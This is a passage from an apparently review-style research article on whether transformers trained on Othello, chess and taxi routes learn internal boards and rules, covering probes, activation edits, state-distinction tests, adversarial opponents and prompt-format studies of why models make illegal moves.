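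However, because Classic and NoMidFlip differ only in how discs flip, the circuit may only determine which of two possible contents each square has where the two games differ, rather than represent a general rule such as "the middle disc stays". Under either interpretation, the network's predictions depend on a signal that separates the consequences of two update rules, which an encoding of one board would not provide.

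The circuit also suggests that a model can make illegal moves by applying the rules of a different game. When Chawla and colleagues disabled it, the total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115. That rise was about a third of the new illegal probability. The same thing could happen to general-purpose models, which were trained on text about many variants of chess, although nobody has shown that it does.

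Networks don't always handle two games in this way. In DelFlank, the variant in which a move removes trapped discs, only about 19 of 20 million random games would still be legal in Classic at move 10. When a long transcript was legal in both games, the network trained on this pair treated it as Classic. In the fifth layer, a probe for the DelFlank board correctly identified 67 per cent of squares, compared with 99 per cent for the Classic probe.

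Steering the second or third layer towards DelFlank made DelFlank moves much more probable, while steering the fifth had almost no effect. Steering the second layer also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe to 77 per cent. The network seems to select a game in its early layers and then represent mainly that game's board. All of these findings come from one small architecture trained on equal mixtures of two artificial games, so they may not carry over to a model that has learned thousands of rule systems from text.

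### Recognising a broken rule

Cao and colleagues looked in Othello-GPT's activations for signs that a move had broken a rule. Their probes detect illegal moves and sort them by the rule they break. They trained the probes on legal games with one move replaced. The examples from a given point in a game shared all their earlier moves, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising unusual openings.

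The probe that separated legal from illegal moves had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen illegal move would score higher than a randomly chosen legal one 94% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The probe for the separate kinds of violation did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because the rule against them is the simplest and requires no knowledge of who owns which disc.

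They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. If z_t is the list of activations in the sixth layer after move t, the detector measures the length of the step from the previous move,

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

and compares it with the average μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the steps at the same point in legal games:

g_t = −(d_t − μ_t)/σ_t

A shorter step than usual gives a higher g. The final score is proportional to the average of g over moves t through t+3 minus its average over the four moves before t.

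This detector had an AUROC of about 0.68 overall, with about 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing but only about 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. When Cao and colleagues measured the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations, the best of eight designs raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75. These results are modest, and at the threshold they chose for the raw activations, the detector wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the legal moves.

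Like the probes, the detector can't show that the network identifies a move as illegal before playing it, because the detector uses activations from that move and the three after it. The later moves came from the original game, so some may no longer have been legal on the altered board. The very low probability that the network gives illegal moves is better evidence that it identifies them in advance.

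The inserted moves may also differ from the network's own mistakes. Cao and colleagues drew them at random from all the illegal squares, so most were moves that Othello-GPT would hardly ever make. Some games that the network generated itself also contained illegal moves, but they didn't report how well the detector or the probes worked on those. If Othello-GPT plays an illegal move because its encoded board assigns a disc to the wrong player, the move is legal on that board, and the activations may look normal afterwards. If the encoded board is right but a pattern neuron fired when its pattern was absent, the violation might show up in the activations one move too late.

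## Does legal play show that the rules were learned?

The easiest way to judge whether a model has learned a game is to check how often its moves are legal, which requires no access to its activations. Othello-GPT's moves are nearly always legal, even on openings missing from its training games, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that the model can't be relying on a look-up table. However, a model that doesn't rely on one could still have some of the rules wrong.

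A low overall error rate can hide a weakness in a rule that seldom applies. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the top prediction of the released Othello-GPT was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions from random games, or 0.06 per cent. Just after a player had forfeited a turn, which the transcripts don't mark, the rate was 1.33 per cent. Forfeits are rare, so these errors hardly affect the overall rate.

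The rate also depends on how many moves are legal, which is why guessing does so well in cumulative Connect-4. Chawla and colleagues correct for this with the score

α = 1 − D(P ‖ Q) / D(P ‖ U)

Here P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the model's, U gives every move the same probability, and D measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Guessing uniformly scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Their network trained on ordinary Othello scored 0.995. This is a better measure than the legal-move rate, but it still tests only one move ahead.

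### Looking more than one move ahead

Two positions can have the same legal moves now and different ones later. After 1.e4 e5, and after 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8, the pieces stand on the same squares and White has the same legal moves. White can't castle in either position, because a bishop and a knight are in the way. The continuation Nf3 Nc6 Bc4 Nf6 O-O is legal only in the first game, since White's king has moved in the second. No shorter continuation is legal in one game and illegal in the other, so a model that did not track past king moves could still predict the next move perfectly in both positions.

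The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, generalizes this idea. Two states are different exactly when some continuation is legal from one but not from the other. Vafa and colleagues used the theorem in 2024 to design two tests, distinction and compression.

Let L(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q. Let L_m(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after transcript s, where accepting a continuation means giving each of its moves a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. The boundary B between states q₁ and q₂ is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, each ending at the first move that is illegal from q₂. The castling line above is in the boundary between those two positions. Nf3 Nc6 is not, because it is legal from both.

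The distinction test uses transcripts s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states. If B_m is the boundary implied by the model's own predictions, the two scores are

recall = |B ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B|

precision = |B_m ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B_m|

Suppose the true boundary between two transcripts consists of ten castling lines. A model accepts all ten after the first transcript, 1.e4 e5, but it also accepts four of them after the second, in which the king has moved and returned. Its own boundary therefore includes only six of the ten, so its recall is 6/10. If it also wrongly rejects two legal continuations after the second transcript that it accepts after the first, its boundary has eight members, of which six are correct, so its precision is 6/8.

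The compression test uses two transcripts that lead to the same state, such as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5. Both allow the same continuations, so the true boundary is empty, and any continuation that the model accepts after only one of them is an error. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of transcripts and failed the pair if the model rejected any of them after the second transcript. This standard is strict, because 30 continuations of 50 moves involve 1,500 checks, and a model with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing each check would pass only about 22 per cent of pairs.

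### Random and championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games.

| Othello model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

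The model trained on random games scored close to perfect on the strict compression test, while the championship model did no better than an untrained network. The test used boards that at least two of 1,000 simulated random games had reached, so most of them must have come from the opening.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the models with detours. As a model generated a game, they sometimes replaced its move with another legal move, either a random one or the one to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The table gives the percentage of games in which the model made no illegal move.

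| Training games | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | Random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship | Least likely | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random | Random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Random | Least likely | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

The championship model was more fragile than the second column of results suggests. When the experimenters replace 1 per cent of moves, about 55 per cent of 60-move games contain no replacement. If the model played legally throughout all of those games, it did so in only about a quarter of the games that contained a random replacement.

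Its perfect record without detours is also misleading. At the 5.17 per cent error rate that Li and colleagues measured for this model, only about 4 per cent of 60-move games would contain no illegal moves. The model did much better in its own games, presumably because its own moves led to familiar positions. A person who knew the rules of Othello could make a legal reply to a strange move, even if it was a bad one.

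Legal play in unfamiliar positions is therefore better evidence that a model has learned the rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a chess model that always moved legally in ordinary positions. The model made legal moves 99.36 per cent of the time in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and 95.96 per cent of the time in Horde, where one side has a mass of pawns instead of the usual pieces. A model that had only learned which moves are common in ordinary games would be unlikely to do so well.

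### Why random games can teach the rules better

Random games separate illegal moves from bad ones, because every legal move is equally likely. A model that wrongly excludes one of ten legal moves will be badly wrong a tenth of the time. In championship games, excluding a terrible move hardly hurts its predictions, because strong players rarely make such moves. Random games also reach many positions that good players avoid.

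The two Othello collections differed too much in size to show how much this matters. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, where each move is a turn and the state is the current intersection and the destination. Nearly all the models' predicted turns were legal, but compression precision was 0.10 for the model trained on shortest routes, 0.05 for one trained on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and 0.50 for one trained on random walks. The traffic model was larger than the plain shortest-routes model and trained on 14 times as much text, so having more purposeful routes was not enough to improve the score.

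In chess, the advantage of random games is less clear. Balogh and Jelasity found that models trained on large collections of human games resisted adversarial opponents better than models trained on random games, but failed much more often when the games began with random moves. Their better resistance may be partly because all the models always played the move they rated most probable. Random games teach a model which moves are possible, but if it gives each of 30 legal moves a probability of about 3 per cent, it will play an illegal move that it mistakenly gives 4 per cent. A model trained on human games concentrates its probability on a few good moves, so the same small error would do no harm.

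### The probability threshold

Balogh and Jelasity object that the compression and distinction tests depend on an ad hoc threshold. The objection matters more for the championship model than for the model trained on random games. If a position has ten legal moves, the random-game model gives each about 10 per cent and illegal moves almost nothing, so a threshold of 1 per cent separates the two groups easily. The championship model may give a legal blunder a probability of 1.2 per cent after one transcript and 0.8 per cent after another that leads to the same board. The compression test counts this as a failure to recognise the board, although the predictions hardly differ.

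A perfect predictor of human games could also fail the compression test because the order of the moves is evidence about who is playing. Karvonen's chess models, for example, estimated the players' strength. A perfect predictor may therefore make different predictions for two transcripts that reach the same board, so the championship model's score of 0.00 does not by itself show that it fails to recognise when two games have reached the same board. The detour test is better evidence against the model because it uses only the model's top prediction and needs no threshold.

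Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold for the taxi models. The results for the model trained on random walks were:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No threshold gives a perfect result on all three measures, so the model falls short of the true map at every threshold, but how far it falls short depends on the threshold. At 0.0001 the model looks fairly good. The two models trained on shortest routes, however, have a distinction recall below 0.35 at every threshold.

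*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares active neurons instead of setting a threshold on output probabilities. Its compression score for two prompts is the number of neurons active on both divided by the number active on at least one. By this measure, a transformer that wrote out intermediate steps grouped prompts by the state they led to.

### A reply from inside the taxi model

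Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it included impossible streets and flyovers. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose the turn that led from there to the destination.

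Under this explanation, the model has a good map but makes illegal turns because it misidentifies the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, and the signal for the current one weakens when the taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become stronger and favour a turn that doesn't exist at the current one.

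Beckmann and colleagues also challenged the usual reading of the compression test. In each of 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, the activations encoded that intersection after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed but moved the destination farther away, compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Since the routes hadn't changed, the test must have been measuring how hard the continuation was as well as whether the model recognised the shared state. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every turn raised compression precision from 0.524 to 0.691.

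This reply is convincing for the random-walk model, but not for the models trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections with the same accuracy. The behavioural tests are still useful, because a model that loses track of its position still gives wrong directions. But a low compression score doesn't show whether the map or the tracking is at fault.

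Training can also encourage a model to represent the same state in the same way. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a single state. They added a training target in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, this raised compression precision only from 0.523 to 0.556, although it made the connections between intersections easier to recover. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several tokens at once also improves compression on the taxi routes.

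### Which boards a model treats as alike

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a trained model learns something new. A few examples never fully determine a pattern, so any learner has to extrapolate, and its tendency to extrapolate in certain ways is its inductive bias. If a network extrapolates based on the Othello board, then after learning the label "1" for one transcript, it should give the same label to other transcripts that reach the same board.

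To test this, they gave each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled transcripts, and recorded its predictions for others. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same pre-trained network each time. The two scores are

R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

They then rescaled both so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. They took the transcripts from reordered versions of one ten-move opening, so that a network couldn't do well just by detecting that two transcripts contained the same moves.

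| Network | Legal top moves after training (%) | R-IB, untrained / trained | D-IB, untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2 | 0.228 / 0.632 | 0.990 / 0.797 |
| LSTM | 99.6 | 0.438 / 0.563 | 0.681 / 0.610 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | 0.708 / 0.703 | 0.843 / 0.624 |
| Mamba | 99.9 | 0.303 / 0.682 | 0.929 / 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9 | 0.468 / 0.653 | 0.896 / 0.694 |

Learning Othello made every network more likely to treat different boards as alike. It also made four of them, but not the transformer, better at treating identical boards alike. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's D-IB rose to 0.853 and its R-IB fell to 0.578.

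The networks were especially likely to merge different boards that had the same legal next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of such boards and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but recovered enough of the board for the legal next moves to be correct.

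*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* reports that probes of an Othello model read a square less accurately when its content didn't affect which moves were legal next, and that the gap grew in deeper layers. Encoding such a square doesn't detectably help the model predict the next move. The model still encodes it to some extent, because the information may help with later moves and because the same weights process every turn, including turns when the square matters.

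So the merging is partial, and it doesn't have to cause illegal moves later. A transformer that doesn't track a disc on one turn can go back to the transcript when that disc becomes relevant. This may be why the Othello model trained on random games distinguished boards so well over long continuations, even though the transformer in the 2025 experiment tended to merge boards with the same next moves.

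### Legal play and new tasks

Merging is more of a problem when the task changes. For example, once an Othello disc's row, column and diagonals are all full, nobody can flip it and its colour can't affect which moves are legal. A model trained only to predict legal moves can then ignore that colour, but the colour is still needed to work out who is winning.

Vafa and colleagues tried a task of this kind, fine-tuning networks to predict which player had more discs after each move. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without that training. Prior training on Othello helped all five networks on this task and on two others, which involved counting discs in the top half of the board and along its edges. The networks must have kept information about the board that was useful for more than choosing the next move.

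Vafa and colleagues also argue that networks with better inductive-bias scores transfer better to these tasks. They combine the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but omit the signs. The correlations are negative when calculated from the published scores of all ten trained and untrained networks, largely because one untrained RNN had an extreme ratio and transferred badly. The probe measures how a network extrapolates from a few arbitrary labels, but these results don't show that its scores predict success on a new task. For example, the trained transformer had the second-lowest D-IB of the ten networks but the second-highest accuracy at identifying which player had more discs.

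## Does a wrong internal board cause the invalid moves?

If a wrong internal board causes a model's illegal moves, many of those moves should be legal on that board. This is often true for chess models trained on few games, but in the largest experiment on the question, it was mostly false for the best-trained models. However, that experiment read the board from the network's last layer, where the board may no longer affect the move.

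### Sorting illegal moves by type

Toshniwal and colleagues looked for signs of a wrong board without using a probe. For each of 1,000 positions, they gave their chess models the transcript and a starting square, then sorted the illegal destinations the models predicted by type of error. A "syntax" error is a move that a piece of that type could never make, such as a bishop moving along a row. In a "path obstruction", another piece is in the way. A "pseudo-legal" move obeys the piece's movement rule but leaves the player's own king in check.

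| Training games | Syntax errors | Path obstructions | Pseudo-legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more training games, the models almost stopped mistaking one type of piece for another. The other two kinds of error fell more slowly. To avoid them, a model has to infer the locations of several pieces from the transcript and combine that information.

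Another model trained on 15,000 games was given a letter for the piece type before every move, in both training and testing. It made one syntax error instead of 168, so most of those errors came from not knowing which piece stood on the starting square. But path obstructions rose from 48 to 99, presumably because the model now moved some pieces in the right direction but through other pieces. Illegal moves fell by half overall, from 260 to 130. So a wrong internal board causes many of the illegal moves, at least in a poorly trained model.

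The errors that remain after more training are harder to interpret. A model that moves a rook through a pawn may have failed to track the pawn, or it may not have learned that rooks can't jump. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that accounting for blocked paths and checks is so hard to learn that the models partly mimic their training games instead. The model trained on 200,000 games did especially badly when its king was in check and the prompt required it to move another piece. It chose an illegal destination in 16 of 33 such positions, although a legal one always existed. Strong players would seldom make those moves, so the model had few examples to learn from, but choosing a legal destination in these positions also requires exact knowledge of the board.

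### Opponents that look for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity tested the models' worst cases instead of their average performance. They call a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. If W(s) is the set of valid continuations after a sequence s, and m(s) is the model's choice, soundness requires that

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid s with W(s) ≠ ∅

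A single counterexample disproves soundness, while no number of legal moves in ordinary games can prove it.

They trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six game collections and four training targets. Each model had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three collections contained random games, and the others contained high-quality games, games played by Stockfish, and human games from Lichess. One target was ordinary next-token prediction, and another was the even spread over legal moves described earlier. The other two added a board probe to each of these and trained it together with the network, so that training also rewarded the network for making the board readable.

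Each model then played Black against programs that always made legal moves. The games began with ten moves from a training game, and the model always played the move it rated most probable. The strongest program, the illegal-move attack, considered each legal move a for White and chose the one that maximised

max M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b

where M is the probability that the model gives a reply. The board attack, mentioned earlier, instead tried to make the decoded board inaccurate. If models choose their moves from that board, this attack should also produce many illegal moves.

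The table gives results for six of the models, all trained on next-token prediction. An attack succeeds if it causes at least one invalid output during a game.

| Training games | Legal moves in test games (%) | Illegal-move attack succeeds (%) | Board attack succeeds (%) | Illegal moves under board attack that are legal on the decoded board (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34 | 99.6 | 88.6 | 38.6 |
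| 2 million random | 99.14 | 99.9 | 77.9 | 27.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.86 | 97.2 | 54.1 | 14.4 |
| 10 million random, trained with a probe | 99.85 | 97.6 | 52.8 | 5.1 |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85 | about 39 | about 6 | 19.3 |
| 16 million Lichess, trained with a probe | 99.83 | about 35 | about 4.5 | 2.3 |

None of the 24 models was sound. The twelve trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary test games, yet the illegal-move attack got some of them to make an illegal move in nearly every game. These results are compatible because the attack searches for positions where errors are likely. In ordinary games, a model with an error rate of 0.15 per cent has about a 95 per cent chance of making 35 moves without an error, if errors are independent.

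The success rates overstate how often the models made illegal moves, because they also count games in which a model wrongly predicted that the game was over. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move attack produced an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games and a false ending in 50.2 per cent. In the Lichess collection, about 70 per cent of games stop before the rules would end them, mostly because a player resigns, agrees to a draw or runs out of time. A model trained on these games can therefore be expected to predict endings in unfinished positions. When White played the moves that the Lichess model predicted, the model gave a false ending in 21.2 per cent of games and an illegal move in 3.0 per cent. The false endings fit the completion account well, but they are weak evidence about whether the model had the wrong board.

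Game length also inflates some of the results. Many models, especially those trained to spread probability over the legal moves, suddenly became unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the models don't use an abstract board that would work at any length. The architecture could also explain the failure, because it learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for later places had no training. When they repeated the study with 24 LLaMA models, which encode places differently, some could play legally beyond move 150. These models were otherwise even less sound.

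### Random openings

The Lichess model looked fairly robust when its games began with familiar moves, but less so when Balogh and Jelasity started them with random legal moves. The illegal-move attack succeeded in 66.7 per cent of games after ten random moves by each player, 78.5 per cent after twenty and 86.4 per cent after thirty. An opponent that kept playing at random succeeded in 24.4, 36.0 and 49.5 per cent of games respectively, compared with 10.7 per cent after familiar openings.

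Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model doesn't capture the abstract rules of chess. The increase shows that the model's good record depended on familiar positions, but not which part of the process failed. A model could represent exactly how each piece moves and still misrepresent where the pieces are in an unfamiliar game. To tell whether the rules or the board was wrong, we need to know what board the model represented when it made each illegal move.

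### Illegal moves on the decoded board

Only 19.3 per cent of the illegal moves that the ordinary Lichess model made under the board attack were legal on the decoded board, so an error in that board can't explain the other roughly four-fifths.

Balogh and Jelasity define this figure in two opposite ways. In a caption, they define it as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, but in the main text, they define it as the share that are also illegal there. Only the caption's definition fits the conclusion that the attack doesn't work by misleading the probe. The results for the Lichess model trained with a probe also support the caption's definition. That probe decoded almost every square correctly in ordinary test games, so nearly all the model's illegal moves should be illegal on the decoded board too. The figure for that model is 2.3 per cent, which makes sense only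 as the share that were legal.

The 19.3 per cent for the ordinary Lichess model is probably about 11 moves out of 57, because the board attack succeeded in only about 6 per cent of 1,000 games. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 31 per cent. But the other models' results are consistent with this one. The share ranged from 2 to 19 per cent across all twelve models trained on the three largest collections, and from 26 to 58 per cent across the eight trained on 500,000 games. As in the errors Toshniwal and colleagues reported, a wrong board explains many mistakes in models that have seen few games, and a smaller share of the mistakes that remain after more training.

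The board attack made the decoded boards much less accurate, but it beat the Lichess model less often than random moves did. Training the Lichess model with a probe made its decoded board almost perfect, yet the illegal-move attack's success rate fell only from about 39 to about 35 per cent.

Balogh and Jelasity call the benefit of this extra training negligible, which seems too strong. After thirty random moves by each player, a random opponent beat the ordinary Lichess model in 49.5 per cent of games and the model trained with a probe in 34.3 per cent. Better information about the board may therefore prevent some mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

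### The layer that the probe reads

The main objection to these results is that Balogh and Jelasity's probe reads the last layer. The successful board edits in Othello and chess changed middle layers, or many layers at once. By the last layer, a network may already have used the board to score the possible moves, and any board information left there may no longer affect the move.

Chawla and colleagues have direct evidence that edits to the last layer come too late. They used the rotation that converts ordinary Othello into its relabelled version. Applying it at any of the first seven layers gave nearly normal predictions throughout the game. Applying it at the eighth and last layer worked well for the first prediction, but the predictions got worse as the game went on. They explain that an edit there can relabel the output but can't change the computation that has already produced it.

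A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model uses the board in the form the probe reads. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained identical transformers on Othello and three simplified versions of it. Probes read the board well in every model, but each simplification made edits to the internal board less effective. The drop was large even in a version where the next move still depends on tracking the whole board. Their layer-by-layer results suggest that the standard Othello model forms its board in the middle of the network.

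The objection is especially damaging to another piece of evidence from Balogh and Jelasity, which compares two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction of change in the activations that would correct the decoded board, and the other is the direction that would improve the next-token prediction. Across the 24 models, the average cosine distance between them ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that decoding the board and predicting the next token rely on independent parts of the representation.

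But the gradients could be almost at right angles even if the board determined the move. For ordinary next-token prediction, the gradient at the last layer x is

∂L/∂x = Uᵀ(p − y)

where U contains one output vector for each token, p is the model's list of probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. This gradient shows how to change the tokens' scores directly. It contains no information about how earlier layers calculated those scores. Suppose the sixth layer uses the board to work out that a bishop can reach a4, and the network then stores the score for a4 in a direction unrelated to the board. The two gradients at the last layer would be nearly perpendicular, although the board had caused the move. A gradient measured at the sixth layer would pass through the later computation and could reveal the connection.

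The choice of labels may also make the probe less accurate. Balogh and Jelasity label pieces as white or black, whereas Nanda and colleagues' Othello probes and Karvonen's chess probes label them relative to the player to move. The choice matters a great deal in Othello, where *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a linear probe for black and white does worse than a prediction that ignores flips. It should matter less in chess, where pieces never change colour. Even so, Balogh and Jelasity's probe read 97.0 per cent of squares correctly in the ordinary Lichess model, while Karvonen's probes read more than 99 per cent correctly in models trained on the same collection.

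At 97.0 per cent accuracy, the probe gets about two squares wrong on an average board. If it misses the piece that the model moves, the move will look illegal on the decoded board even if it was legal on the board the model used. If it misses a piece that blocks the path, an illegal move can look legal. The 19.3 per cent could therefore be too low or too high.

This objection doesn't fully rescue the wrong-board explanation. The models trained with a probe can work out the position almost perfectly in ordinary games, yet they still make illegal moves. A wrong board could explain those moves only if the models choose them using a different, less accurate board than the one the probe reads. This is possible, because the extra training rewarded an accurate board only in the last layer, but nobody has found this second board.

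The types of error give some evidence that doesn't depend on the probe. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the invalid outputs into seven types. Only two of these, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate a wrong board. Two other types were always among the most common: choosing a piece with no legal move, and a mixed group that included jumping over pieces, castling illegally and moving a king next to the enemy king. The illegal-move attack produced more errors that might involve the rules than the other attacks did. These errors could still come from a wrong board, since a piece may have no legal move only because of a pin the model missed.

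Models trained on random games had the most trouble with the king, while those trained for next-token prediction on large collections of skilled or human games had the most trouble with pawns. A patchwork of local rules like Othello-GPT's could explain the king errors. In chess, unlike in Othello, a missing rule can directly produce an illegal move, since a king move can fit the piece's movement pattern but be illegal if a distant enemy piece attacks the destination square.

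### Attention when a move is illegal

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues looked for the source of illegal moves in attention, the only part of a transformer that carries information from one move to another. They tested the championship Othello model and one of Toshniwal and colleagues' chess models on random legal games, unlike the games the models were trained on.

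Their method treats the last layer's attention as a record of which moves depend on which. Let A be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the attention that move i pays to move j, and let D contain only its diagonal. They calculate

C = (D⁻¹A)(D⁻¹A)ᵀ

and use C as though it were a table of covariances between moves. Statistical tests then determine which moves are independent of each other once other moves are taken into account. In one Othello game, the method linked Black's second move to Black's first, which had flipped the disc that made the second move possible.

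The confidence score for the resulting structure is

R = H_ind − H_dep

where H_ind is the entropy, or spread, of the p-values from tests that found independence, and H_dep is the entropy of those that found dependence. When the structure is clear, the first group should be evenly spread and the second should cluster near zero, which gives a high R.

On average, 95 per cent of the Othello model's moves were legal, but only 88 per cent were legal after 15 moves. R was higher on average before legal moves than before illegal ones, and the difference was statistically significant for transcripts of 15 to 22 moves. In both games, the rate of legal moves rose with R. When Rohekar and colleagues switched off some of the last layer's attention heads, the rate of legal moves fell less for the heads with the lowest scores than for those with the highest.

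This result fits the idea that models make illegal moves when they fail to gather the right information from the transcript. It is weaker evidence that the model's internal board is wrong, because R measures how clear-cut the dependencies are, not whether they are correct. A difficult position could also both make the attention less clear-cut and cause an illegal move. The analysis uses only the last layer, so it has the same limitation as Balogh and Jelasity's probe. The evidence is a difference in average confidence, which is too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that the model fails to capture a causal structure when it makes illegal moves.

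### Why repairing the board is difficult

A better test would be to repair the encoded board at a middle layer just before the model makes a real mistake. Davis and colleagues have the tools for this. They trained a 12-layer chess model on 94 million Lichess games, and 99.9 per cent of its recommended moves were legal. Their probes decoded the board most accurately at the seventh and eighth layers, which is another reason to distrust a test at the last layer.

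Their edits can be quite precise. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave a 75.8 per cent probability to capturing on d5 with the e4 pawn. They then edited the activations so that Black's pawns appeared to be on e5 and d7 instead of d5 and e7, which left the e4 pawn with no legal move. The probability of moving that pawn fell almost to zero, and the probability of moving the d2 pawn rose to 76 per cent.

The 88 per cent success rate of their linear-probe edits comes from a larger test, in which they removed the piece the model was about to move from the encoded board. Even without an edit, the model gave 41.0 per cent of its probability to moves that would be legal without that piece. The edits based on sparse autoencoders also scored about 41 per cent, so they did little better than no edit. A random edit of the same size as the probe edit left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75 per cent of the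 time, which shows that the direction of the edit mattered.

Even the successful edits made the model worse at choosing legal moves. Before an edit, it gave only 0.3 per cent of its probability to moves that were illegal on the real board. Afterwards, it gave 11.2 per cent to moves that were illegal on the board the experimenters wanted. An edit meant to correct the internal board could therefore replace one invalid move with another, so a failed repair wouldn't prove that the board had been right. A successful repair wouldn't prove much either without a control edit of similar size. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives an example from another chess transformer. Edits along a direction for pinned pieces changed the model's evaluation of positions, but control experiments weakened the case that the pins caused the change.

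Davis and colleagues' model also made real mistakes that would suit a repair experiment. Most of its illegal recommendations came immediately after a pawn promotion, the only chess move that changes a piece's type. Editing the promoted piece's square in the encoded board should correct the next move if the model still encoded a pawn where there was now a queen, but should do little if the model was trained on too few promotions to predict the text that follows one. Davis and colleagues favour rarity as the explanation, since only about one token in a thousand marks a promotion, but rarity could equally have prevented the model from learning to update the board. They didn't examine the encoded board when the model made these mistakes.

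Othello offers an even better opportunity to test this, because edits to Othello-GPT's internal board are cleaner and the games that Cao and colleagues had the model play by itself already contain real invalid moves. No published study appears to have tried to correct such moves by repairing the board.

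## Why general-purpose models make invalid moves

Companies don't let outside researchers edit the activations of models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so most evidence about why these models make invalid moves comes from changing the prompt. A model that receives only a transcript has to work out the position, find a legal move and write it in a readable form. If the prompt gives the position, the model can't fail by losing track of the game. If the prompt also lists the legal moves, the model only has to choose one and copy it.

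Models that reason at length make many of their illegal moves because they lose track of the game, but several other models do no better when the position is in the prompt. The tested models date from 2023 to early 2026, and many ran with little or no reasoning, so the results are more useful for finding causes than for estimating how often the newest models fail.

### A transcript or a position

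*ChessArena* tested models on 1,000 positions from games that language models had played. The prompt gave either the position in FEN or the game so far as a conversation, with an average of 47 turns. Each format came with and without a list of the legal moves. The table shows how often the models chose a legal move.

| Model | Position (%) | Transcript (%) | Position and list (%) | Transcript and list (%) |
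|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7 | 43.6 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 68.7 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
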